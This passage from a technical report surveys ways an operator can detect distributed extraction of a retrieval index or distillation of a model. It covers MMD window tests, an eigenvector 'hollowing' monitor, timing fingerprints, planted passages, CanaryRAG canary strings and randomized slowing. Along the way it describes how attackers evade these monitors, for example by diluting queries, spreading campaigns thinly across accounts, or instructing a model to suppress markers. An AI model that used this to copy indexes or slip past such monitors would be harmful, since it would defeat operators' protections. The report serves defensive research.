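Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to attack queries that are close in meaning to legitimate ones. Detection may also be weak on a retrieval index, because someone copying the index asks about the same collection as everyone else.

The test still did better than older detectors. PRADA, which examines the distances between one client's queries, had worked well on some image classifiers. When Liu and colleagues applied its original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help identify attackers.

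Detection improves quickly as the attackers' share rises because MMD² grows with the square of that share. The random variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the window size, so detecting half the share equally well requires a window four times as large. In a test on five of the pairings, with attackers at 5%, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

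The campaign in the invented service sends 4,000 of about a million queries a day, which is 0.4% of the traffic, or six queries in a window of 1,500. By the same arithmetic, the operator would need windows of about 234,000 queries to detect it as often as Liu and colleagues detected attackers at 5% of traffic. The service handles that many in under six hours. However, a test this sensitive would also be triggered whenever 0.4% of ordinary customers' questions changed, which could happen after a product recall or at the start of a working week.

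Khilar ran a version of the MMD test on real chats and found that ordinary changes in traffic cause many false alarms. With a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues got 0.3%, most likely because they split their legitimate queries at random, so their test windows had the same mix of subjects as their past traffic. Khilar compared each week with earlier weeks, as an operator would have to. The 0.3% figure is therefore best read as the false-positive rate when traffic doesn't change.

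The test also depends on past traffic being free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of that traffic with attack queries, detection of attackers at 5% fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the test flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows, because a window without attack queries now looked unusual.

A flagged window doesn't identify the accounts responsible. An operator can narrow the search by testing only part of the traffic, such as queries from new accounts, which also raises the attackers' share of the queries tested. Suppose 5,000 accounts in the invented service are new, and the campaign runs 1,000 of them. If the other 4,000 each send ten queries a day, the campaign sends about 9% of the new accounts' queries. The operator should compare these queries with those that earlier accounts sent when they were new, because new users probably ask different questions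 from established ones.

### From a window to a group of accounts

Khilar's own monitor does look for particular accounts. Once a week, it searches for a group whose queries are unusual in the same way:

1. **Make a fingerprint of each account's topics.** The monitor embeds every query and picks a few hundred random directions in the embedding space. For each direction, it turns a query's position into an arrow of length 1 that points at some angle, and adds up the account's arrows. Four similar queries give nearly parallel arrows with a total length close to 4. Four unrelated queries partly cancel out and typically give about 2.
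2. **Compare it with recent traffic.** The monitor subtracts the total that the same number of average queries from the previous four weeks would give. It then rescales the result so that ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. What remains is the account's deviation from normal, and asking about a popular subject no longer makes an account stand out.
3. **Compare the accounts with one another.** A matrix with one row and one column per account records how far each pair deviates in the same direction.
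4. **Remove each account's own contribution.** The diagonal of the matrix compares each account with itself, and the monitor sets it to zero. It also subtracts the week's average deviation and scales every account to the same size. Each remaining entry is the cosine similarity between two accounts' deviations. Khilar calls this step hollowing.
5. **Select the most coherent group.** The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each account a weight, and accounts that deviate in the same direction as many others get large weights. The monitor selects the fewest accounts that together carry half of the total weight.
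6. **Score the group.** The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad subject without forming clusters of near-duplicates. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is unusually high compared with past weeks.

Hollowing solves two problems. Without it, a single account that asks only about chemistry homework can dominate the matrix because it deviates so strongly from average traffic. An attacker can also hide by diluting each account's queries with ordinary ones, which makes the deviation smaller but leaves its direction roughly the same. Suppose two accounts both deviate by 6 in one direction, and dilution reduces this to 3. The product of their deviations falls from 36 to 9, but their cosine similarity is still 1. In practice, the ordinary queries add random variation, so the cosine falls somewhat.

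Tests contradicted the theory behind Khilar's score, which was that people who distil a model remove near-duplicates from their prompts, while groups of ordinary users do not. The version without hollowing caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often than campaigns of generated ones, and exact repeats hardly affected it. It responds to any group that concentrates on a subject ordinary traffic rarely covers, including some legitimate customers, as the next section explains.

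### What the monitor caught

Nobody has published a dataset of real traffic that labels the attacking accounts. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, explains that providers have little reason to release one because it would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour the detectors recognise. Researchers therefore usually add artificial attack campaigns to public data.

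Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each network address as an account. In most tests, the monitor covered only accounts with at least ten queries in a week. In each test, 50 of the accounts belonged to the campaign. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so that none stood out by volume. Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of traffic, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The table shows the share of those later weeks in which each version detected the campaign. Both versions had a false positive rate of just under 2%.

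| Campaign | Without hollowing | With hollowing |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the queries replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' queries, chosen so that half are about maths | 0% | 4% |
| Real users' queries, chosen at random | 0% | 0% |

The hollowed monitor's detection rate for diluted campaigns varied with the set-up. It was between 50% and 57% across three random versions of the campaign, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's accounts with at least five queries instead of a sample of the more active ones. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns during the development weeks, even without dilution.

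These results are strong evidence that comparing accounts can reveal a campaign that no single account reveals, but they depend heavily on the subject of the queries. During the development weeks, the version without hollowing caught 93% of campaigns about maths and 62% of those about code, but only 1% of those with a broad mixture of instructions. Copying one product's documentation might resemble the maths campaign, but copying a whole index means asking about everything in it, which is closer to the broad mixture.

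An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. When the version without hollowing raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but these colluders made up 12% to 31% of the campaign. With 50 colluders, that is 6 to 16 accounts. An investigator could start from these accounts but couldn't measure the whole group's coverage from them alone.

Attackers who evaded the monitor gained less from the answers they collected. Khilar trained a small model on each campaign's prompts and answers. With 3,000 queries, the undiluted maths campaign raised the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 points. The campaigns that no detector caught raised it by at most 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when an attacker chose queries to reduce MMD. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Both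 results come from single tasks, and Khilar found no such tradeoff with models that already had the skill.

A copier who imitates ordinary users would reach less of the index. The invented campaign would cover about 21% of it rather than 70%. This drawback may be more dependable than the one for distillation, because it depends on which passages people ask for, not on how a particular model learns.

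### Small campaigns among many accounts

Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, but they make up 1% in the invented service. To study smaller shares, Khilar kept the same 50-account campaign and added ordinary accounts, drawn from different weeks of the year. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor caught the campaign. The multi-group version uses up to 20 eigenvectors of the hollowed matrix instead of one, and scores the group derived from each.

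| Accounts | Colluders' share | Without hollowing | With hollowing | Multi-group | Multi-group, diluted campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The hollowed version fails abruptly because a larger population contains more groups of ordinary users with something in common. Once one of these groups is more coherent than the campaign, the leading eigenvector picks out that group instead, and the monitor scores the wrong accounts. When Khilar computed the score for the true colluders, it exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the campaign was still unusual enough to detect.

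The multi-group version's apparent success on this problem in the table depends on thresholds that no operator could set, because Khilar chose them after seeing how the test's ordinary traffic scored, to give a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. With thresholds based only on past traffic, the best false-positive rate was 5%. At that rate, in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, the monitor caught 53% to 100% of undiluted campaigns and 3% to 10% of diluted ones. Khilar found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

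Mixing accounts from different weeks may also have made the test too easy, since it breaks up groups of users who ask about the same thing in the same week. An operator should therefore not expect this monitor to find a campaign like the invented one without help. Splitting the accounts into smaller populations doesn't solve the problem either. When Khilar put one colluder in each part, every detector failed because no part contained a group to find.

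### Starting from a few known accounts

The monitor is much more useful when the operator already knows some of the colluders. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign and added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the colluders, at population sizes where the hollowed version had found almost none by itself. The known accounts already give the direction of deviation to look for, so the operator only has to rank the other accounts against it instead of searching through possible groups.

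These results depend on the same idealised thresholds, and Khilar also decided how many accounts to add using the campaign's true size, which an operator would not know. With 15 of 50 colluders known, adding 50 more accounts would bring in at least 15 honest ones, because only 35 colluders would remain.

Even so, combining the two kinds of evidence is the most promising approach in Khilar's results. If a rare device configuration linked 300 of the 1,000 accounts in the invented campaign, the operator could rank the other 99,700 accounts by how closely their topics match those of the 300. The operator can also start from the monitor's alarm. If the alarm names a dozen accounts, the operator can check them for a shared card or address, and any link may lead to more accounts.

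Timing can extend a list in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with 20% of the accounts in a group and used the times of requests and answers to rank all the others. The ranking relies partly on accounts taking turns. If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next query, no more than eight accounts are busy at once. After 20 minutes of traffic, a randomly chosen account from the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time, across several common ways of dividing the work among accounts. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so timing can show that accounts share software but not what they use it for.

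### Relays

A relay may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary users by its queries, because ordinary users wrote them. Khilar proves a general limit on detection in such cases. If a legitimate group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-positive rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. If one appears every week, the limit is 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

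The limit applies only if the relay's accounts behave like ordinary ones. A relay could produce an odd mixture of subjects if it sends several customers' questions through one account, or an unusual concentration if it forwards only difficult questions. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody knows how much these differences would help detection.

The timing of requests exposes some coordinated accounts. In three hours of real traffic from a model-serving platform, Khilar found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, in which every account had made almost the same number of requests. The detector classified each group as a relay that uses its accounts in strict rotation. A relay that picks an account at random for each customer's request does not produce this pattern.

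A relay that saves every answer still collects only the passages that its customers' queries retrieve. If the 300,000 queries of the relay that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot followed general demand, they would reach about 36% of the invented index instead of 95%. That 36% would include practically all of the popular passages, which may well be the ones worth stealing, so coverage understates the damage from a relay.

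### Clusters that people review

Anthropic has used clustering to find coordinated accounts on its own service. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for instance by its topic. The system embeds the summaries, groups similar ones, and has a model write a title and description for each group. Analysts then browse the groups.

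One large group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

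These campaigns were real, unlike the ones that Liu and colleagues and Khilar constructed. But the paper reports only three successes, not how many campaigns the system missed or how many suspicious groups turned out to be harmless. In a separate test, the system put synthetic chats into the right broad category 94% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well it finds attackers. The researchers say the system is not useful for rare behaviour, because it depends on many similar conversations. The accounts in the cases they describe also repeated themselves, which someone carefully copying an index would not do.

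Anthropic does not automatically penalise accounts because of these groups. A small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts and read flagged conversations for safety investigations. The system excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts.

An index operator could copy this approach fairly cheaply. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, summarising a million queries would cost about $490, and short queries may not need summaries.

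### Fingerprints built from retrieved passages

An index operator could fingerprint an account by the passages it retrieves instead of the text of its queries. Rewording or translating a question would then barely change the fingerprint, as long as the search returned the same passages. The database detector from Mathew and colleagues also uses results, but it examines one query at a time, and Qi and colleagues use retrieved passages only to measure attacks. The defence in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* checks answers for planted tokens. No published study appears to have tested linking accounts through the passages they retrieve.

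A detector that linked accounts by counting the passages they share would probably fail, because it would connect honest customers and leave a copier's accounts apart. In the invented service, two honest accounts that send 120 queries each and follow general demand will have between 11 and 12 passages in common on average, because both retrieve popular passages. Two accounts that belong to a copier and draw evenly from the whole index will share only between one and two on average over the same number of queries.

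A better fingerprint would be the number of passages an account retrieved on each subject, minus the number expected from ordinary demand. Accounts that draw evenly from the index would all retrieve less than expected on popular subjects and more than expected on neglected ones. Their deviations would therefore point in the same direction, and hollowing could reveal this even if the accounts also sent ordinary queries.

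However, this works only if the accounts explore the index in similar ways. If a copier gives each account different subjects, their deviations will point in different directions, and the accounts will look like unrelated specialists. Someone distilling a single skill from a model cannot divide the work so easily, because every account needs to ask about that skill.

Accounts that divide an index between them may still leave a trace, because they overlap less than independent users would. Khilar shows mathematically that a group covering a space too evenly produces an eigenvalue below the expected range. None of the real attacks in the study did this, but they were attempts to copy models rather than an index. Suppose 1,000 accounts each retrieve 1,000 passages from the invented index. If they drew at random, about 37% of pairs would share no passage, so one such pair is not evidence of coordination.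 But it would be practically impossible for all of the roughly 500,000 pairs to share no passage by chance. Real copiers would not divide the index this neatly, since their searches would keep returning some of the same popular passages.

An operator could test these fingerprints by running an extraction attack against a copy of its index and adding the results to past weeks' logs as if they came from many accounts. Because the fingerprints tend to select accounts that reach rarely retrieved parts of the index, the operator should choose a group of accounts from one month's logs and measure how much of the index it covers in the next month's.

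## Legitimate traffic that looks like extraction

Suppose 300 students have an assignment due on Friday. Many of them open new accounts, and they ask similar questions through one university network on the same few evenings. An operator that looks for near-duplicate queries, shared IP addresses or accounts with synchronized activity would flag this class long before it found someone carefully copying the index. The table lists the main kinds of legitimate traffic that cause these false alarms.

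| Legitimate traffic | Signals it sets off | What often gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Retries and search-as-you-type | Query volume, near-duplicates | Mostly the same passages each time |
| Evaluation suites and uptime probes | Query volume, near-duplicates, unusual subjects, regular timing | The same questions on every run |
| Company templates | Near-duplicates across accounts, shared cards and addresses | The accounts openly belong to one customer |
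| Classes and news events | Near-duplicates across accounts, activity in step, new accounts | Many people retrieve the same few passages |
| Shared office or carrier addresses | Account linkage | Unrelated subjects and separate histories |
| Audits and literature reviews | Coverage, new passages per query, rare passages | One subject, few accounts |
| AI agents | Query volume, speed, near-duplicates | Bursts of searches that each serve one question |

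### Retries, probes, templates and reviews

Some search boxes send a query after every keystroke. Typing "warranty x200" then produces up to 13 queries, and a dozen such searches would exceed the invented service's limit of 150 a day. The operator can avoid this by counting only the last query in a run where each query extends the previous one. The passages returned for the earlier queries should still count towards coverage, because the user received them.

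An uptime probe is a program that checks whether a service is working. A probe that sends the same question every minute makes 1,440 queries a day, but it retrieves the same ten passages until the index changes. An evaluation suite is a fixed list of test questions that a customer runs after each change to its own software. A suite of 500 questions retrieves at most 5,000 passages on its first run and almost nothing new on later runs. Counting new passages therefore distinguishes both from extraction, except during a new suite's first run, which looks just like the start of a copying campaign.

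Templated queries are harder to identify as legitimate. A retailer's software may ask for the warranty period of every product the retailer stocks, from several accounts, and each query may return new passages. The queries and results would look the same if someone were using a template to copy the index, so the operator has to know who the customer is to tell the two apart.

A shared address can link many unrelated users. Mobile carriers often put many subscribers behind one public address, and companies do the same with their staff. In the chat data behind Khilar's monitor, each "account" is likewise a network address that several people may share.

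Audits and literature reviews set off counters that most other users do not. Researchers doing a systematic review in medicine try to find every study relevant to a question, and an auditor may need every contract of a certain type. Both need high coverage of one subject, as does someone stealing that part of the index. The query logs and benchmarks discussed below do not label such users, so they cannot be used to measure how often this kind of false alarm occurs.

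### How often ordinary queries resemble one another

The best figures on how often queries repeat come from research on semantic caches, which reuse stored answers for similar questions. Xin and Abouelseoud tested caches on public collections of web searches and chat prompts, as did Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. The table shows the share of queries that matched an earlier one at three cosine similarity cut-offs.

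| Queries | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches (Xin and Abouelseoud) | 85.6% | 28.1% | 10.9% |
| Web searches (Cui and colleagues) | Not tested | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| Chat prompts (Xin and Abouelseoud) | 99.7% | 72.8% | 36.1% |
| Chat prompts (Cui and colleagues) | Not tested | 65.6% | 32.3% |

The two studies use the same collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The chat figures are too high for ordinary traffic because a language model wrote many of the prompts as paraphrases of others. The web searches come from a real search log. If about a quarter of the invented service's queries were near-duplicates of earlier ones, ordinary customers would send 250,000 near-duplicates a day, while the whole campaign sends 4,000 queries.

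Some of these matches resemble a template sweep. According to the collection's labels, about 17% of the matching web searches at a similarity of 0.97, and 40% of those at 0.80, needed a different answer from the query they matched. Those labels are unreliable at high similarity, but ordinary traffic clearly contains many pairs of similar queries that need different answers.

Other estimates vary widely. In *QVCache*, Göçer, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that 30% to 40% of web searches are variants of previous ones. For chatbots and RAG systems they cite up to about 70%, but one of the studies behind that figure counted any pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a small production system where 15% to 20% of queries within a session were near-duplicates, at a similarity cut-off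 of 0.90. An operator can't assume that any of these rates apply to their own system, because they depend on the embedding model, the cut-off and the number of stored queries. But all of them are too high for near-duplicates alone to justify suspicion.

### AI agents that search

An AI agent may split one question into parts, search for each, read the results and search again. A customer who uses such an agent can exceed volume limits without intending to copy the index.

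The largest public record of such searches comes from DeepResearchGym, a search service for people who build research agents. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.44 million requests that the service received between June and December 2025. They came from only 558 network addresses, an average of about 26,000 each. The researchers grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, of which 48% contained a single query, compared with about 78% in earlier studies of people searching the web. In sessions with more than one query, 56% of queries followed the previous one within ten seconds, and 89% within a minute.

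The researchers then had a language model classify how each query differed from the one before. The table gives the averages for about 339,000 consecutive pairs. The last column is the number of documents that both queries returned, divided by the number that either returned.

| Change from the previous query | Share of pairs | Cosine similarity | Words in common | Results in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
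| Near-repeat | 32% | 0.97 | 82% | 78% |
| Narrower | 22% | 0.78 | 40% | 23% |
| Broader | 9% | 0.80 | 45% | 23% |
| New angle on the same topic | 37% | 0.55 | 25% | 7% |

A near-duplicate alarm would go off for about a third of an agent's steps, but most of those steps return documents the agent already has. In fact-finding sessions, the share of near-duplicates rose to 43% by the ninth step. The agents may have been stuck in loops or checking their evidence, but the logs are not enough to tell which.

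People and agents also repeat themselves in different ways. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one set of research questions, 12% of people's queries within a session were exact repeats, compared with 5% of agents' queries. Yet the queries agents derived from the same question shared between 35% and 83% of their words, depending on the collection. Fuzzy matching would flag much of this repetition, most of which exact matching would miss.

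The number of new passages per query, one of the coverage counters, should separate an agent from a copier better than similarity does. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 runs in which an agent received ten documents per search. All ten were new on the first search, but the average fell to 7.6 on the second, 6.6 on the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. A copier who drew evenly from the invented index would still find almost ten new passages per query after 120 queries. The contrast disappears if the operator measures whole accounts instead of sessions, because an agent that moves to a new question starts finding new documents again.

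Search agents can also make a legitimate account's coverage look suspicious. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that one agent's searches returned an average of 60.5 different documents per difficult research question. A customer who gave such an agent 20 unrelated questions a day would retrieve about 1,200 passages daily, as many as each account in the invented campaign collects in a month.

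A few agent runs send far more searches than average. In tests by Pezzuti and colleagues, one agent sent 186 searches for a single question, although it averaged about half a search per question on that collection. A service with a daily limit of 150 queries would have blocked this run as extraction. The researchers note that people usually give up after two or three reworded queries, whereas an agent that cannot find a good answer may keep going. These were small open-source agents, and newer ones may get stuck less often.

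### The benign-coordination barrier

Classes, companies and agents all produce groups of accounts with something in common. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group each week will therefore find one even if nobody is copying anything. Khilar concludes that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive legitimate group that week, and calls this the benign-coordination barrier. Khilar's evidence comes from model distillation, but the argument applies to any search for unusual groups.

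An operator can measure the barrier by recording the highest score that any group of accounts reached in each of many weeks without a campaign. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the barrier is the score that this weekly maximum stays below 99% of the time. A campaign sets off the detector if it scores above the barrier. The barrier depends only on legitimate traffic, so the operator can estimate it without having seen an attack.

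Khilar simulated legitimate users of an image classifier and attackers who sent 10,000 queries between them. With 100 accounts and no clusters among the legitimate users, the tests caught every campaign. Khilar then added a cluster of ten legitimate accounts that sent half their queries to one narrow region. The tests caught none of the campaigns, because the cluster's queries were several times as concentrated as the attackers'.

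Real traffic is less extreme, but its coordination changes over time. Khilar measured how strongly accounts deviate together, using the leading eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix, and divided it by the value obtained after shuffling the queries among the accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean the accounts had no more in common than chance would produce. On the same chat service, the ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later test weeks, so an operator has to keep measuring the barrier.

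The limit Khilar proves for relays applies to any legitimate group that behaves exactly like a campaign. Suppose such a group appears in 20% of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. In 100 weeks without a campaign, the detector can raise only one false alarm, so it can flag the group in at most one of its 20 weeks, or 5%. A week with a campaign looks the same as a week with the group, so the detector catches at most 5% of campaigns.

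If the operator could recognise this legitimate group and exclude it nine times out of ten, it would remain in only 2% of weeks. By the same arithmetic, the limit on detection would then rise from 5% to 50%.

Evaluation suites come close to this worst case. Khilar simulated legitimate customers running GSM8K, a standard test set of school maths problems, from a few accounts. In the development weeks, groups of 3 or 10 accounts set off the two-scale test, the version of the monitor without hollowing, 79% to 80% of the time. Distillation campaigns built from maths problems set it off about as often. The next table gives the results for the later weeks.

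| Version of the monitor | Test set run from 3 accounts | Test set run from 10 accounts | Maths distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 88% | 87% | 86% |
| With hollowing | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-group | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Hollowing helps with the smallest group because three accounts form only a weak pattern. With ten accounts, it flagged the legitimate customers every week. MMLU, a broader test set that covers many academic subjects, set off the two-scale test in only 2% to 7% of the development weeks.

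A customer testing a chatbot on one product's manuals would probably look like the maths group. A customer testing it on the whole index might go undetected by this kind of monitor, as MMLU mostly did, but would trigger coverage alarms.

### Registering tests and following sessions

The simplest way to handle evaluation traffic is to ask customers to register it. A customer could declare which accounts run its tests, how many questions the tests contain and how often they run. The operator would then exclude these accounts from the search for coordinated groups.

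A copier could register too, so the operator should keep counting the passages that these accounts retrieve. A declared suite of 500 questions should retrieve at most 5,000 passages, plus any that are new or changed in the index. If the account is still retrieving new passages beyond that allowance on its tenth run, it is doing something else and should lose its exemption. The operator could offer auditors and reviewers an export of one subject under a contract, which is quicker for them and keeps their queries out of the log.

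For agents, the operator can check whether searches form coherent sessions. Ning and colleagues compared each new query with the open sessions at its network address and added it to the one it continued best. If no session was close enough in meaning, they started a new one. They also closed any session after ten minutes without a query, because only 0.92% of the query pairs their model judged to be continuous were more than ten minutes apart. Unlike splitting by a fixed time gap alone, this method can separate agents that search at the same time from one address.

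Unlike a program that works through a list of unrelated topics, an agent that works on one question should stay near its subject and find fewer new passages as the session goes on. Ning and colleagues found that 54% of the new words in agents' queries appeared in documents already retrieved in the same session. But attacks can be coherent too. RAGCrawler also builds its questions from earlier answers, so it might score just as well on this measure.

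Legitimate sessions can also jump between distant subjects. *One Retrieval to Cover Them All* (Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes someone setting up a website who asks about domain names, page templates and payments, which serve one purpose but lie far apart in the index. In a collection of 6,221 support articles, one search found on average 41% of the articles that a session needed, and reaching 70% took four searches. The researchers built these sessions from groups of related articles, many of them artificial, so the figures do not describe observed customers. Still, an operator that treated every change of subject as suspicious would probably flag many legitimate users who have several things to do.

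### Rare passages and human review

Checking whether queries reach rarely used passages is a better way to distinguish classes, news events and retries from extraction. Göçer and colleagues cite a large industrial system that divides its index into partitions of similar items. In one day, queries reached only about 15% of the partitions. If other indexes are similar, most ordinary traffic stays within a small part of the index, and someone copying the index has to query outside it.

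If each of the 300 students in the class sends ten queries about the assignment, the 3,000 queries might return a few hundred passages in total, most of which other customers also retrieve. In one day, the invented campaign's 4,000 queries could return about 39,000 different passages, most of them rare. This difference distinguishes the class from the campaign even if the students' queries look suspicious, but it does not distinguish a historian, an auditor or the first run of a broad evaluation suite.

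A person has to decide the remaining cases. Khilar advises operators to have someone review each alarm before acting against an account. Khilar estimates that the multi-group monitor would flag about 160 legitimate accounts a week in a population of 100,000, the size of the invented service. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 50 hours each week.

The reviewer can save time by starting with checks that don't require reading queries, such as whether the accounts belong to a known customer, whether they have registered a test, and how many rare passages they have retrieved together. The reviewer can then read the queries and, after that, contact the customer. A copier can invent an explanation, but a company with a real evaluation suite can usually show the suite.

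### Planted passages

An operator can also add passages to the index that no genuine question should reach, then watch for accounts that retrieve them. Detecting these retrievals requires only the log of passage identifiers. A chatbot's operator can remove a planted passage after the search and before the model sees it, so that no honest user reads it.

The closest published work is about copying models. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes planting knowledge to attract programs that extract a model's knowledge by following one concept to the next. The planted knowledge has to be true, of little use to the attacker, attractive to the extraction program and far from legitimate users' questions. It includes outdated medical ideas such as humoral pathology, the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The researchers remove candidates that overlap with the terms of useful tasks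 and measure how far the rest are from legitimate queries.

Suppose the operator of the invented service plants 1,000 passages, or 0.1% of the index. An account in the campaign receives 1,200 results a month, so if those were a random sample of the index, about 1.2 of them would be planted. If one honest query in 100,000 reaches a planted passage by accident, the service's 30 million monthly queries would produce 300 accidental hits, spread over almost 100,000 accounts.

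The operator would therefore need at least two hits from an account to have strong reason to suspect it. About 340 of the campaign's 1,000 accounts would have that many in the month. If the accidental hits were spread evenly among honest accounts, the expected number of honest accounts with two or more would be below one. The operator could start with these 340 accounts and look for others with similar queries or shared metadata.

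Real results would be worse for two reasons. First, attacks do not retrieve passages evenly, and planted passages that are far from honest users' questions may also be far from a copier's. If the campaign reached planted passages only a tenth as often, about seven of its accounts would have two hits. Second, accidental hits would cluster, since a historian of medicine has good reason to ask about humoral pathology and may do so all week.

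Planting passages also requires care because top-k search returns results even when nothing relevant exists. A misspelt or meaningless query may retrieve a planted passage, and a planted passage may be a hub that appears for many unrelated queries. Before relying on planted passages, the operator should run a month of past queries against the index that contains them and delete any planted passages that come up.

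### Markers that reveal copied text

CanaryRAG, the defence in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, inserts short, meaningless strings into the retrieved passages before the language model receives them. A normal answer should not contain these strings. If one appears, the model is probably repeating its passages word for word, and the system stops the answer before the string reaches the user. Unlike a planted passage, which detects unusual reach in the search results, CanaryRAG detects leakage in the model's output.

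An attacker might tell the model to omit or disguise the markers. CanaryRAG guards against this by running a second copy of the query in parallel, with an added instruction to print the markers. If too few appear in the second answer, the user's query probably contains instructions that suppress them, and the system raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the defence on three chatbots, against two attacks that try to make the model repeat what it retrieves.

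| Measure | Without CanaryRAG | With CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Passages recovered, across the six tests | 49.6% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 8.8% |
| Average recovery, relative to no defence | 1 | 0.04 |
| Computation, relative to no defence | 1 | 1.9 |

These figures understate the protection, because the researchers let each attack continue after its first alarm. In a separate test on one chatbot, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of standard attacks and 94.1% to 95.6% of attacks designed to evade it. Without the second run of the query, it detected only 23.4% to 51.8% of the evasive attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.08% to 0.15% of legitimate queries.

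This is strong evidence that CanaryRAG works against attacks that demand the original text, but it would probably miss a copier who asks ordinary questions, since ordinary answers leave the markers out. The researchers accept this limit because they consider targeted questions an extremely inefficient way to rebuild a large collection. RAGCrawler's results with such questions weaken that argument, although it gathered facts more than original wording. CanaryRAG is also a poor fit for some services, such as a legal chatbot that quotes statutes on purpose and may print the markers along with the quotation.

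### Slowing a group at random

All of these checks rely on watching traffic. Khilar instead proposes an experiment in which the operator slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and sees whether the group's work moves to other accounts. If it does, the same party probably controls both sets of accounts.

The operator first chooses a group of accounts to slow and a separate set to watch. Each week for 12 weeks, it tosses a coin to decide whether to slow the group. If software moves delayed queries to accounts that still get fast responses, the watched accounts will send more queries during the slow weeks or just after. The operator measures this increase and calculates what it would have been under every other possible schedule.

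There are 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 schedules that include at least one slow week and one normal week. If only 20 of them give an increase at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 20/4,094, or about 0.5%. Holidays, news and gradual changes in traffic cannot invalidate the test, because they do not depend on the coin tosses. The operator therefore needs no model of ordinary traffic, which makes this test more reliable than one whose threshold comes from past weeks.

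Khilar simulated the test by adding a campaign of 50 accounts to real chat traffic. In 120 runs where no work was moved between accounts, the test gave one false positive at the 1% level. When the slowed group contained about half of the campaign, the test caught every campaign that moved its delayed work. Campaigns that did not move their work escaped the test but lost 40% of their throughput. In the largest population, of 10,000 accounts, the slowed group contained the entire campaign, so the campaign had no unslowed accounts to move work to.

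Legitimate companies move work between accounts too. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts whose software switches to another account when one becomes slow (failover). When the operator slowed half of the accounts, the test gave a positive result 82% to 98% of the time. How often this would happen in practice depends on how many customers use failover, which only the operator can find out.

The test also harms legitimate users. At the precision Khilar measured for the multi-group monitor, the operator would slow between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The test also takes twelve weeks, which is too long for the invented campaign because that finishes in 30 days. Khilar tested only weekly periods, but daily ones could in principle shorten the test to a week, since seven periods would give 126 schedules, just enough for a p-value below 1%.

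A gentler version changes the answers instead of the speed. In a small simulation, each answer ended with one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random. If one account receives a suggestion and another account asks that question, the two may be sharing answers. When a campaign followed 10% of the suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks 62% of the time. A legitimate team that shared its answers set off the test exactly as often. The test never detected a campaign whose prompts were fixed in advance.

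## How thresholds are set

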